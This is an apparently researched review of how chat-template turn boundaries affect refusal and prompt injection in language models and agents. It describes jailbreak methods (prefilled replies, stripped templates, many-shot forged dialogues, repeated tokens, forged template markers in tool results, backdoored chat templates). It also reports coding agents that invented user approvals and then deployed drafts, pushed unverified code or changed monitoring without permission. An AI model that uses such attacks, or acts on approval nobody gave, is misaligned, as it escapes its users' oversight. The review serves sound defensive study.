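A probe that compares ordinary harmful and harmless requests can't separate recognizing harm from refusing, because the model normally refuses the harmful requests and answers the rest. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The paper tests whether the activations for these exceptions are closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

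| Where they read the activation | Harmful request, answered | Harmless request, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Last token of the template | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations at the end of the request correlated with whether the request was harmful, and those at the end of the template with what the model was about to do.

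The researchers also took one direction from each position and added it to the activations for harmless requests. Either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two by refusal rates alone. They then appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

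This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, since a direction that represented harm should have produced "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction left the model's assessment of the request unchanged, because a push towards refusing would favour the word "No" whatever that assessment was.

Leong and colleagues also found that successful attacks on Llama-3-8B weakened the harmfulness signal at every template position. In failed attacks, the signal at the last few positions started low but rose sharply in the middle layers. They concluded that successful attacks disrupt the processing of harm. But they derived their probe from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, so near the end of the template it may have measured the decision to refuse rather than harmfulness.

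Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that some attacks suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal caught 75 percent of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a similar split, in which attacks suppressed certain attention heads in early layers while others in the middle layers remained active. Disabling a few of the early heads made models answer requests they normally refuse.

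However, some attacks may also prevent the model from recognizing harm. *HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that attacks suppress both before the reply begins. An altered boundary could therefore prevent a refusal either by keeping the model from recognizing harm or by breaking the link between recognizing it and declining to help. Tests that count only refusals can't distinguish between these two causes.

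### Inserting the assistant header again

If a decision to refuse forms in the template region, repeating those tokens might make the model decide again. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this after placing the beginning of a harmful answer in the assistant's turn and letting the model continue it. The boundaries were all genuine, but the model was already past the start of the reply, where refusals usually occur.

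Refusal rates on one set of requests fell from about 100 percent to below 10 percent in most of the models, including gpt-oss, when the reply already contained 25 tokens of harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25 percent after 100 tokens. Inserting the assistant header in the middle of the reply raised Claude's refusal rate above 95 percent, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

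Linear probes trained on 600,000 samples to tell harmful replies from harmless ones were more than 99.5 percent accurate in every model family when applied to an inserted header. Probes on the last token of the reply were substantially worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word "assistant" often worked best, and any token from the header worked much better than a line break.

Inserting the header tests whether a boundary causes refusal, but the result has two possible explanations. The header tokens may gather evidence of harm from the preceding text, as the probes suggest. Or the header may work because it begins a new reply, and models have learned to refuse at the start of replies. Both may be true. In a DeepSeek model, inserting the header restored fewer refusals although the probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies, so the information was present but the model didn't reliably use it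 to refuse.

The probes worked less well immediately after the prompt, before any reply. This seems to conflict with the 98.7 percent accuracy that Leong and colleagues obtained at that point. The data may explain the difference, since Leong and colleagues used plainly worded requests, while Zhang and colleagues used real conversations and a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

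The newest models in these experiments on the template region, gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and only the header insertion experiments included them. The activation patching covered only six small models from 2023 and 2024.

### When the template is missing or replaced

The patching experiments changed activations, which an ordinary user can't reach. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed the boundaries instead. They gave eight models 520 harmful requests in the normal format, with the special tokens removed, with another model's template, or with the first words of a compliant reply already in the assistant's turn. The table shows how often another model judged the reply harmful.

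| Format | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal template | 3.7% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Special tokens removed | 40.4% | 55.6% | 12.7% | 50.0% |
| ChatML template | 37.9% | 9.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna's template | (normal) | 4.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Reply already begun | 89.4% | 83.8% | 36.4% | 84.2% |

Removing the boundaries greatly increased harmful replies in all four models, which fits the theory that refusal depends on the template region. But when foreign templates replaced the boundaries, the Llama models still refused almost everything, and Mistral gave fewer harmful replies with either foreign template than with its own. These models evidently needed only some recognizable sign that an assistant's reply should follow, not the exact tokens from their training.

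ChatML's markers aren't part of Llama 3's vocabulary, so the model presumably received them as ordinary tokens. Lookalike markers can cause a model to misidentify who is speaking, but here they seem to have helped preserve Llama 3's refusals.

Jiang and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that safety training transfers between templates. Vicuna gave harmful replies to 37.9 percent of requests in ChatML, nearly as many as with no special tokens. For GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 6.3 percent in the normal format to 77.7 percent with Vicuna's template, slightly more than the 76.9 percent without special tokens. The researchers couldn't run these tests on Gemini or Claude, whose interfaces don't let users change the template.

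Removing the markers changes more than refusal. A search for typical refusal phrases found none in 90.6 percent of Vicuna's replies, but the judge rated only 40.4 percent harmful. About half the replies therefore neither refused nor provided anything harmful. Some may have continued the user's text instead of answering it, which Hugging Face warns can happen when the assistant header is missing. A model may stop refusing because it no longer treats the text as a conversation in which it is the assistant.

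In the last row of the table, the template is intact, but the user has written part of the assistant's turn, so the model has to continue a reply that already agrees to help. This was the most effective change in all four models, which again suggests that refusal is concentrated at the start of the reply. The imitated reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested was also in the model's style, but it stayed in the user's turn.

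Retraining can reduce a model's dependence on the template. After 20 passes over examples of these altered formats, Vicuna gave no harmful replies when its special tokens were missing, but its score on a ten-point test of conversation quality fell from 6.28 to 6.02.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the template in methods that try to restore refusals after training has removed them. With one such method on Llama 2, attacks succeeded 3.1 percent of the time when the defence used the same template as the attack, but 46.3 percent when the defence used a raw format. The study tested older models (Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2).

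### Hundreds of forged turns

Adding many turn boundaries to a prompt can also weaken refusal. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a single prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant complies, then put the actual request at the end. On several tasks, five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently got it to comply.

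The researchers measured the average negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. With n exchanges, it followed a power law:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here C sets how unlikely the answer is with few exchanges, α sets how quickly more exchanges help, and K is a floor. Suppose that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. These numbers are invented, but they show the shape of the curve:

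| Exchanges | −log P | Typical probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few exchanges, but it didn't reduce α. In the example, doubling C to 16 would raise the number of exchanges needed to reach 36.8 percent from 64 to 256. An attacker therefore needed a longer prompt, but the attack still worked. Training the model specifically to resist such prompts also failed when the prompts were long enough.

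The model may treat the forged turns as its own past behavior and continue in the same way, or it may learn a pattern from the examples in the prompt, as it would for any other task. Anil and colleagues swapped the "user" and "assistant" labels, translated the labels, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the curve up or down but hardly affected its slope, and they seemed to make the attack slightly more effective. If the attack depended on the model recognizing the harmful answers as its own, swapping the labels should have weakened it, because the swap attributed those answers to the user.

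The content of the forged exchanges mattered more than the number of boundaries. Examples only about discrimination didn't make Claude answer requests about deception, but examples from a wide range of topics other than deception did. Both prompts contained forged turns, so the number of boundaries can't have been the whole cause.

Boundaries still contributed to the learning. As the exchanges accumulated, the model's internal representations of the unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels. A model can therefore learn from the prompt that a new string marks a turn, so blocking only known markers is a limited defence.

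The evidence linking the attack to ordinary learning from examples is that both produce similar curves. Results on six tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia and commonsense questions, also followed power laws, as did simplified mathematical models of induction heads. But the researchers didn't disable induction heads in a real model to see whether the attack stopped working.

The experiments covered models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the exchanges, which suggested that the problem might grow with model size. Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *PANDAS* that variations on the invented dialogues strengthen the effect, and they analyze attention to study why. Neither study shows how models released in 2026 respond.

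### Why the first token attracts attention

Repeating a single word hundreds of times can also disrupt a model, but through a mechanism that normally detects the start of the whole sequence. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It seems to give attention heads somewhere to put their weight when they have nothing useful to retrieve, since the weights must add up to 1.

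Llama-2-7B gave an odd result, in which harmful requests moved attention to the first token instead of the template region. Leong and colleagues suggest this may happen because some attention heads stop retrieving information when the model is about to refuse. They observed only the shift in attention and didn't test whether it affects refusal.

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama 2 identifies the first token. Some attention heads in its first layer attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector ends up different from all the others. One or two neurons in the next layer respond to this difference by adding very large values to the vector, and later layers then attend strongly to the first token.

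The mechanism detects a token that can attend only to itself, rather than a beginning-of-sequence marker. In an ordinary prompt, only the first token of the whole stream meets this condition, so the mechanism can't mark the start of a new turn or a pasted web page. With a document mask, however, the first token of every document meets it. A model trained with masks could therefore treat each document's opening as a sequence start during pretraining, then lose that signal in a conversation.

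Wang and colleagues suspected that models have mechanisms for recognizing early text, and the attention sink may be one of them. But it marks a single token, so it can't by itself explain why their fine-tuned model treated a longer stretch of text as privileged.

### Repeated tokens that resemble a beginning

The first layer can mistake a long run of one word for a first token. All copies of the word have the same input vector, so they also supply the same information, v, when another token attends to them. Suppose k different tokens come before n copies of the word, and the last copy attends equally to everything. It then receives

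(k/(k + n))·(average information from the k tokens) + (n/(k + n))·v

A word that stands alone receives exactly v. With 10 earlier tokens and 1,000 copies of the word, the earlier tokens contribute about 1 percent, so the result is nearly v. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that the last copy's representation approaches that of the word on its own as the number of copies grows.

In practice, the attention heads give more weight to tokens that differ from the current one, so more copies are needed. If each of the 10 earlier tokens has an attention score 3 higher than a copy's, together they still receive 17 percent of the attention at 1,000 copies and 5 percent at 4,000. In the researchers' experiments, the number of copies needed to produce the effect ranged from 450 for a Llama 1 model to 4,000 for Llama-3-8B.

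The repeated tokens activate the same neurons as a real first token and attract similar attention. Yona and colleagues confirmed that these neurons cause the effect by setting their outputs to zero, which greatly reduced the large values at both the first token and the repeated ones. They did this in two Llama generations and in Llama 3 and Mistral models, although the details of the first layer were specific to Llama 2. In Llama 2, not every word produced the effect when repeated, and some groups of different words could produce it without exact repetition.

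Models that reach this state may stop repeating the word and write something unrelated. A Llama 1 model that was repeating "poem" moved on to a looping passage about the United States in the nineteenth century. Editing the model so that only the first position could activate the neuron kept it repeating the word in the reported examples, and changed its scores on five standard tests by less than two points. Similar edits to Llama 2 and Mistral also had little effect on these scores. The continued repetition supports the claim that the false sequence start causes the drift, but the evidence that the edit works is a few examples rather than a measured success rate.

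It is less clear how the false start affects later layers. The unrelated text resembles what a model might write at the start of a new document, and Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated words could make ChatGPT stop following instructions and reproduce training text. Yona and colleagues don't know how the attention sink leads to such leaks. They show that repeated tokens share internal features with a first token, but not that the model represents the conversation as having ended.

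Any connection to refusal is even more speculative. If repetition makes a model stop behaving as a chat assistant, it might also make the model stop refusing, as some models did when Jiang and colleagues removed the special tokens. Yona and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, and their models date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers could test the connection directly by placing a harmful request after a long repetition and measuring refusals with and without the edit to the neuron. If the edit restored refusals, the false sequence start would be one reason the model had stopped refusing.

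## Attack tests and field reports from working agents

Most of the experiments so far scored a single reply, a choice of tool or an internal activation. A working agent takes many steps, and one misread boundary can lead it to send an email, move money or publish a file. Researchers have tested this by forging boundaries in the tool results that complete agents read. Users have also reported cases with no attacker involved, in which an agent wrote the user's next message and then acted on it.

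### Forged templates in complete tasks

*ChatInject* tests four versions of an attack, each placed in a tool result. The first is a plain instruction. The second puts the same instruction inside an imitation of the target model's chat template. The other two replace the instruction with an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually arrive at the attacker's request. One marks the turns with plain role labels, and the other uses the model's template.

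The table shows how often each version succeeded in AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel environments.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction in template | Plain conversation | Conversation in template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
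| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |

On average, imitating the template raised the success rate of the single instruction from 5.18 to 32.05 percent. The invented conversation succeeded 20 percent of the time with plain labels and 39 percent with the template. It therefore helped even without markers, which fits the evidence that models infer roles partly from content. On Llama 4 and Kimi K2, however, the forged conversation was less effective than the single forged instruction.

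On InjecAgent, which checks only for the attacker's tool call, the effects of the two cues depended more on each other. The conversation succeeded less often than the single instruction with plain labels (7.7 against 15.1 percent) but more often in the template (52.3 against 45.9 percent). This may be because a long dialogue inside a tool result looks like an ordinary transcript unless the markers make it look like part of the current conversation.

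The attacks also disrupted the user's task. Without an attack, the Qwen agent completed 80.7 percent of user tasks. It completed 50.9 percent when a tool result contained a plain instruction and 28.3 percent when the instruction was in the template. An agent that mistook the forged turn for a new request might well drop the old one. But GLM-4.5 completed 67.9 percent of user tasks under the template attack, down from 86.0 percent without an attack, so an agent can also carry out both requests.

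### Templates from other models

The researchers sent text to the models through hosted services, so the results don't show whether the forged markers arrived as reserved ids or as ordinary tokens. Attacks that use another model's template give some indication, because most of that template's markers aren't in the target's vocabulary and must arrive as ordinary tokens.

These attacks often worked on closed models, whose templates aren't public. The template of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss raised success on GPT-4o from 6.4 to 40.1 percent in AgentDojo. Grok-2's template raised success on Grok-3 from 8.2 to 37.0 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Five of the seven templates tested on it made the attack less effective than a plain instruction, and the best raised success only from 8.2 to 10.3 percent.

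*ChatInject* infers from such results that many closed models use templates similar to those of open models from the same developer. This is plausible, but a successful attack is only indirect evidence about the target's own template, because a model could also have learned to recognize other formats from its training data.

Among the open models, foreign templates generally worked less well than the model's own. The paper compared templates by their average internal representations in smaller models from the same families, and found that templates more similar to the model's own made better attacks. For example, the Kimi template succeeded on Qwen3 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for the less similar Grok-2 template. The Kimi result isn't a pure test of lookalike markers, because Kimi and Qwen write their end-of-turn markers with the same characters, so Qwen's tokenizer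 may have turned Kimi's marker into a reserved id.

A further test replaced the template's characters with Unicode characters that look almost the same to a person but have different codes. The attack's success rate fell from 54.8 to 17.5 percent on Qwen3 and from 51.4 to 0.3 percent on gpt-oss. These are the same rates as for a plain instruction, so a marker doesn't work just because it looks right to a person. Zhan and colleagues point out that the change removed both the reserved ids and the familiar text, so the test can't show which of them the models had relied on.

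When the researchers instead altered a tenth of the template's ordinary characters at random, the attacks still did better than plain text on all three models they tested. Tokenizers recognize a reserved marker only if every character matches, so damaged markers could only have worked as ordinary text. Some markers probably survived intact, which weakens the evidence that the damaged ones had an effect.

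### Comparing an injection with a real user

A low attack success rate can mean that a model recognized the forgery, would refuse the request from anyone, or couldn't complete the task. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22.8 percent of AgentDojo's user tasks with no attack under way, so its low rates in the first table may partly reflect limited ability.

Edelman and colleagues therefore measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user asked for it. In these control runs, the agent completed one task, and then the user requested the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user requested only the first task, but a tool result contained a forged continuation of the conversation in which the agent replied and the user then requested the attacker's task. The researchers tested each model on more than a hundred random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's office environment.

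They then divided the injection rate by the control rate. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 66.6 percent of the tasks for the real user and 61.7 percent for the forged one:

61.7 / 66.6 = 0.926

The forged user thus got 92.6 percent as much compliance as the real one.

| Model | Real user | Forged user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
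| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Injections succeeded less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Sonnet 5, but the control runs show that this isn't evidence of greater safety. Opus 5 also refused or failed far more of the same requests when they came from the real user, and forged requests succeeded just as often as real ones. The ratio of injected to real-user success rates was above 100 percent, but the excess is within the margin of error, and the researchers doubt that Opus 5 prefers injected requests.

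The ratio isn't quite the probability that a model misreads the source. In the formula given earlier for attack success, a = m·p + (1 − m)·q, the control runs estimate p, the rate at which the model obeys after mistaking the sender for the user. The ratio a/p equals m, the misreading probability, only if q is zero, meaning the model never obeys text that it has correctly identified as tool output. Otherwise

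m = (a − q) / (p − q)

If q were 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, m would be (43.2 − 10)/(65.5 − 10), or about 60 percent instead of 66. The actual q is unknown because the AgentDojo comparison did not include the same requests in undisguised text. The real user also waited until the first task was complete, whereas the forged request arrived while the agent was still working on it. That difference in timing alone might affect compliance.

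### Ordinary tasks and other output formats

Many of AgentDojo's injected tasks look malicious, such as forwarding a security code and deleting the evidence. Edelman and colleagues built a second set of tests to remove this clue. It has 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and any of them can be the user's task or the attacker's. Each requires the agent to read some information and then take one specific action. Without an injection, every model took the right action more than 95 percent of the time.

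When the information contained a forged user turn, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 98.8 percent of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 98.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.5 percent.

The models ranked differently in the two tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio in AgentDojo but did not resist at all in this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model in this test, despite having one of the highest ratios in AgentDojo. Many AgentDojo tasks are suspicious, which may have helped Opus 4.8 notice that something was wrong. A model that relies on such cues would have little protection against an attacker who wanted something ordinary, such as a changed calendar entry.

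Both sets of tests let the attacker's text into the tool result exactly as written. AgentDojo normally converts results to YAML, a format for structured data that can write line breaks and quotation marks as codes. The researchers tested this format and a similar one, JSON, on two models:

| Model and format | Real user | Forged user | Ratio, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, YAML | 57.3% | 49.6% | 86.6% (76.7 to 95.9) |
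| GPT-5.4, JSON | 57.5% | 47.5% | 82.6% (74.6 to 90.4) |
| Claude Opus 5, JSON | 32.7% | 27.3% | 83.6% (75.6 to 91.8) |

The attack failed on Claude Opus 5 with YAML, so the format can matter a lot for a particular model. But neither YAML nor JSON protected GPT-5.4. In JSON, the forged turn didn't begin on a new line, so the models that accepted it weren't relying on the usual layout.

The researchers also found a flaw in AgentDojo's software. For more than 60 percent of the benchmark's task pairs, they could construct an attack that succeeded before the agent had done anything. They didn't use these attacks in their results, but the flaw means that a successful attack in AgentDojo doesn't always reflect a mistake by the model.

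### Why lookalike markers worked better here

Edelman and colleagues used only lookalike markers, but Zhan and colleagues found that forgeries without reserved token ids lost most of their effect on three of four model families.

Part of the difference comes from how each study measured obedience. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed forgeries in ordinary tokens 39.7 percent of the time in InjecAgent, and GPT-5.4 obeyed them 47.8 percent of the time in AgentDojo. But GPT-5.4 carried out the same requests only 49.8 percent of the time when they came from a real user, so the forgeries worked almost as well as real requests. Zhan and colleagues had no such control. The nearest equivalent in their tests is the success rate with reserved ids, which a model can't tell from the markers of a real turn. Dividing the rate for ordinary tokens by that rate gives 90 percent for Qwen3-8B, 41 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 31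 percent for Seed-OSS-36B and 16 percent for GLM-4.5. Only Qwen3-8B falls within the range of 63 to 104 percent that Edelman and colleagues found.

The models also differ. Zhan and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models, including one from the Llama 3.1 generation, while the six in the AgentDojo comparison are newer closed models. A more capable model may be better at working out from the text alone that a new turn seems to have begun. This would fit the finding that Qwen3-8B became much less vulnerable to lookalike markers when it couldn't reason before acting. But no study has varied only the model's ability.

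Edelman and colleagues attribute their success to forgeries that were "implemented correctly", and the design of the forged text probably matters. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed text per model family because they wanted to compare encodings, not find the strongest attack. Their text imitated a system message, which is unusual in the middle of a task. The AgentDojo forgery continued the actual conversation and phrased the attacker's request as a user would, so its content and structure both indicated the user role. On GLM-4.5, Zhan and colleagues found that a forged user turn in ordinary tokens was much more effective than a forged system turn. In the agent attempts by Ye and colleagues, the text around an injected command also strongly affected whether the model followed it.

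When Zhan and colleagues removed every reserved id and searched for the best alternative on each model, the success rate rose to between 70 and 92 percent. But on three of the four models, the best alternative replaced each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar input vector and need not look like a marker. The search shows that ordinary tokens can be nearly as effective as reserved ones, but it doesn't show that text resembling a marker can be as effective.

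Some hosted services may also let reserved ids through, which outside researchers can't check. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Edelman and colleagues also ran two open-weight models whose tokens they could control. In 288 of 300 cases, their AgentDojo injections misled Gemma 4 31B at least once in eight attempts. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 253. One success in eight is a generous criterion, but the results show that lookalike markers can work on recent models even when the tokenizer doesn't turn them into reserved ids.

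### Agents that answered for the user

Forgeries like these exploit a weakness that can also appear without an attacker. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from January with Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, he asked the agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five typos, then wrote that they were all intentional and that it should deploy the article, which it did. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that Dwyer had written the message. In the other case, the agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanking itself and saying that it would check the remaining routes manually.

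In April, Dwyer returned to the subject in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) with reports from other people. One Reddit user had seen Claude write an instruction to shut down a rented H100, an expensive AI processor, and then attribute it to the user. In another report, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history) and treated its own question as approval.

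*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar pattern in agents that were monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, an agent would write itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then act on it. Some of these messages contained requests to monitor the training differently, and the agent did so. The post's two examples come from Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

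A commenter added a case from late March in which Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether to commit a change and update a project file. A notice then appeared that a background agent had finished an experiment, followed by a message that approved both steps and specified a new default setting. Claude began to read the file, but the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed the message. Claude agreed that the message hadn't come from the user and said it had changed nothing.

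Besides continuing without permission, these agents wrote text that sounded like the user, including preferences the user had never expressed, and treated it as if it carried the user's authority.

### Whether the model or the software was at fault

Dwyer suspected the harness, the software that builds the model's input and runs its tools. If the harness had labelled some of Claude's own text as a user message, the text would have appeared in Claude's input as a user turn. Claude would then have had good reason to insist that the user wrote it, which would explain its confidence.

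The other explanation is that the model wrote the user's message inside its own turn and then misattributed it to the user. Chat models can write such messages. In *Magpie* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3's chat model only the tokens that normally come before a user's message, and the model wrote a plausible user request. *What Claude saw below*, a personal essay, describes something similar in ordinary use. Given an open-ended prompt, Claude wrote a request for a darker version of a story about a duck, then an invented dialogue between speakers labelled "Human" and "Assistant" about a paper that the essay's author had worked on.

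Stop tokens normally prevent this from causing trouble, but a model can still write "Human:" in ordinary text without ending its turn. The label then works like a lookalike marker. No reserved marker would indicate a user turn, but a model that infers roles from style and plain labels could treat the text as the user's.

A copy of the exact token stream would settle most cases. It would show whether the invented message was in an assistant turn, meaning the model misread its own text, or in a user turn, meaning the software mislabelled it. The published screenshots and transcripts show what the program displayed, which may differ from what the model received. In the LessWrong commenter's case, Claude Code displayed the approval with the symbol it uses for the agent's output, not the one for typed input. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model misread its own text. The agent's later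 admission is weaker evidence because it came after the user denied writing the message.

Readers of Dwyer's article reported the same problem with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. If these reports are accurate, a fault in Claude Code can't explain every case. Readers also said the problem tended to happen as a conversation neared the model's context limit. That could mean models track turns less well in long conversations, but long conversations also contain more turns in which an error can occur.

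Some reports from June suggest that the model is at fault. *Claude Opus 4.8的灵异事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes developers whose agents accused them of prompt injection. The developers compared these claims with the raw session logs and found no injected text. In one case, the model acted as though the user had confirmed an operation, although the user had said nothing, and pushed unverified code to a repository. The article is a dramatized second-hand account, and a session log may not record every token the software sends. Still, if the log contains no confirmation, it is hard to explain the model's action as the result of a mislabeled user message.

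According to the release notes, Anthropic changed the software in July so that notifications about background tasks state that no person has typed anything. The change is meant to keep the agent from acting on made-up approvals in its own transcript. Anthropic didn't explain in the notes what had produced the false approvals, but the fix suggests that the software around the model contributed, because it makes the software's message clearer. A notification that arrives just after the agent has asked a question appears where the user's answer would normally be. The model could then continue as though the user had answered, as it may have done in the LessWrong commenter's case. Both explanations can therefore be true, with the software creating an ambiguous boundary and the model resolving it wrongly.

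People on LessWrong also worried that an agent might invent a user message permitting it to skip a test, so that it could take a shortcut without appearing to disobey. The reported cases give this only limited support. In the typing-error case, the invented message excused the agent from further work, but in the commenter's case it asked for more work. A model that predicts the most likely next message would produce both kinds of message.

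### Templates that add instructions

An attacker can also alter software so that it puts the wrong text in a genuine turn. In one common format for open-weight models, the chat template is a small program stored in the same file as the model, and it runs before every reply. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, show that someone who republishes a model can make this program insert hidden instructions under certain conditions, without changing the model itself. When active, the hidden instructions reduced average factual accuracy across 18 models from 90 to 15 percent. The models otherwise behaved normally.

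In this attack, the template writes the instructions into a real system turn with real reserved markers, so a model that tracked every boundary perfectly would still obey them. Filters that inspect the user's messages and tool results also miss the added text. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in this format in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates, and its automated security scans didn't flag the altered ones. Anyone who downloads a model from a third party therefore has to trust the template as well as the weights.

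### How often agents mistake the speaker

The benchmarks measure what happens after an attacker has placed a forged turn where the agent will read it. Because the researchers control the text, they can compare a forged turn with a plain instruction or a real user's message and identify what changes the agent's behavior. The resulting rates don't measure how many web pages and emails contain forged turns, or how often an agent in ordinary use would act on one. A finished product may ask the user to confirm certain actions or run separate checks on tool results, which would make it act on forged turns less often.

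Benchmarks are also too small to detect rare errors that occur without an attack. If an agent invented a user message once in 10,000 turns, a test with 400 turns would have about a 4 percent chance of catching even one case, but a service that handled a million turns a day would produce about 100 cases a day. Edelman and colleagues found no misattributed tool results in 1,000 clean conversations, but even that result is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of up to 0.4 percent.

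The field reports have the opposite limitation. They show that agents can act on invented user messages during real work, sometimes with consequences such as a published draft, but not how often, because nobody has counted the turns in which this didn't happen. People are also more likely to notice and post about an agent that gave itself permission to do something harmful than one that invented a "thanks" at the end of a completed task. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months, which could be due to a change in the software, a different kind of work or chance.

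The company that runs an agent is better placed to measure how often the agent cites or acts on an approval that no person typed, because its software records which messages came from a person. It could compare the rate across models, versions of its software, and short and long conversations.

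## Training and design changes meant to make boundaries hold

Some repairs train a model on conflicts between sources, some change the vectors or position numbers it receives, and others check its activations for signs of a mistake. Each repair also tests an explanation of why boundaries fail. If strengthening one cue alone makes a model resist forged turns, then that cue's weakness was part of the cause. But most repairs change several things at once, and researchers have tested only some of them against forged markers.

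### Training a model in whom to obey

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared language models to a computer that lets every program run with the operating system's privileges. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. They call a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it serves the same goals as the higher-ranking ones, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them.

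To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts in messages of different rank. They then trained the model to give the answer the whole request would have produced. For misaligned instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned.

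Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63 percent, and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. It handled such requests worse than before in two tests, one with questions about the system message and one with requests that resembled jailbreaks.

These results don't show whether the model had learned to recognize the role or the hostile wording. When Wang and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on similar data, the results suggested that it had learned the wording. Wallace and colleagues report no separate result for forged boundaries. In one of their examples, the user announces the end of some outdated instructions and then gives new ones. The trained model ignored the announcement, while the comparison model obeyed it.

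### A successor with answers that a program can check

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the hierarchy an exact definition. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions from role i, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains any reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

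If the system message requires JSON and the user asks for Spanish, the model should write Spanish inside JSON. If the user instead asks for plain prose, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request and reply in JSON.

The rule doesn't help if the model accepts a forged user turn, because the model then treats the attacker's instruction as the user's. Read literally, the rule also lets a tool result add any instruction that doesn't conflict with other instructions, such as sending an extra email after writing a summary. Wallace and colleagues' policy of ignoring all instructions in tool results is stricter.

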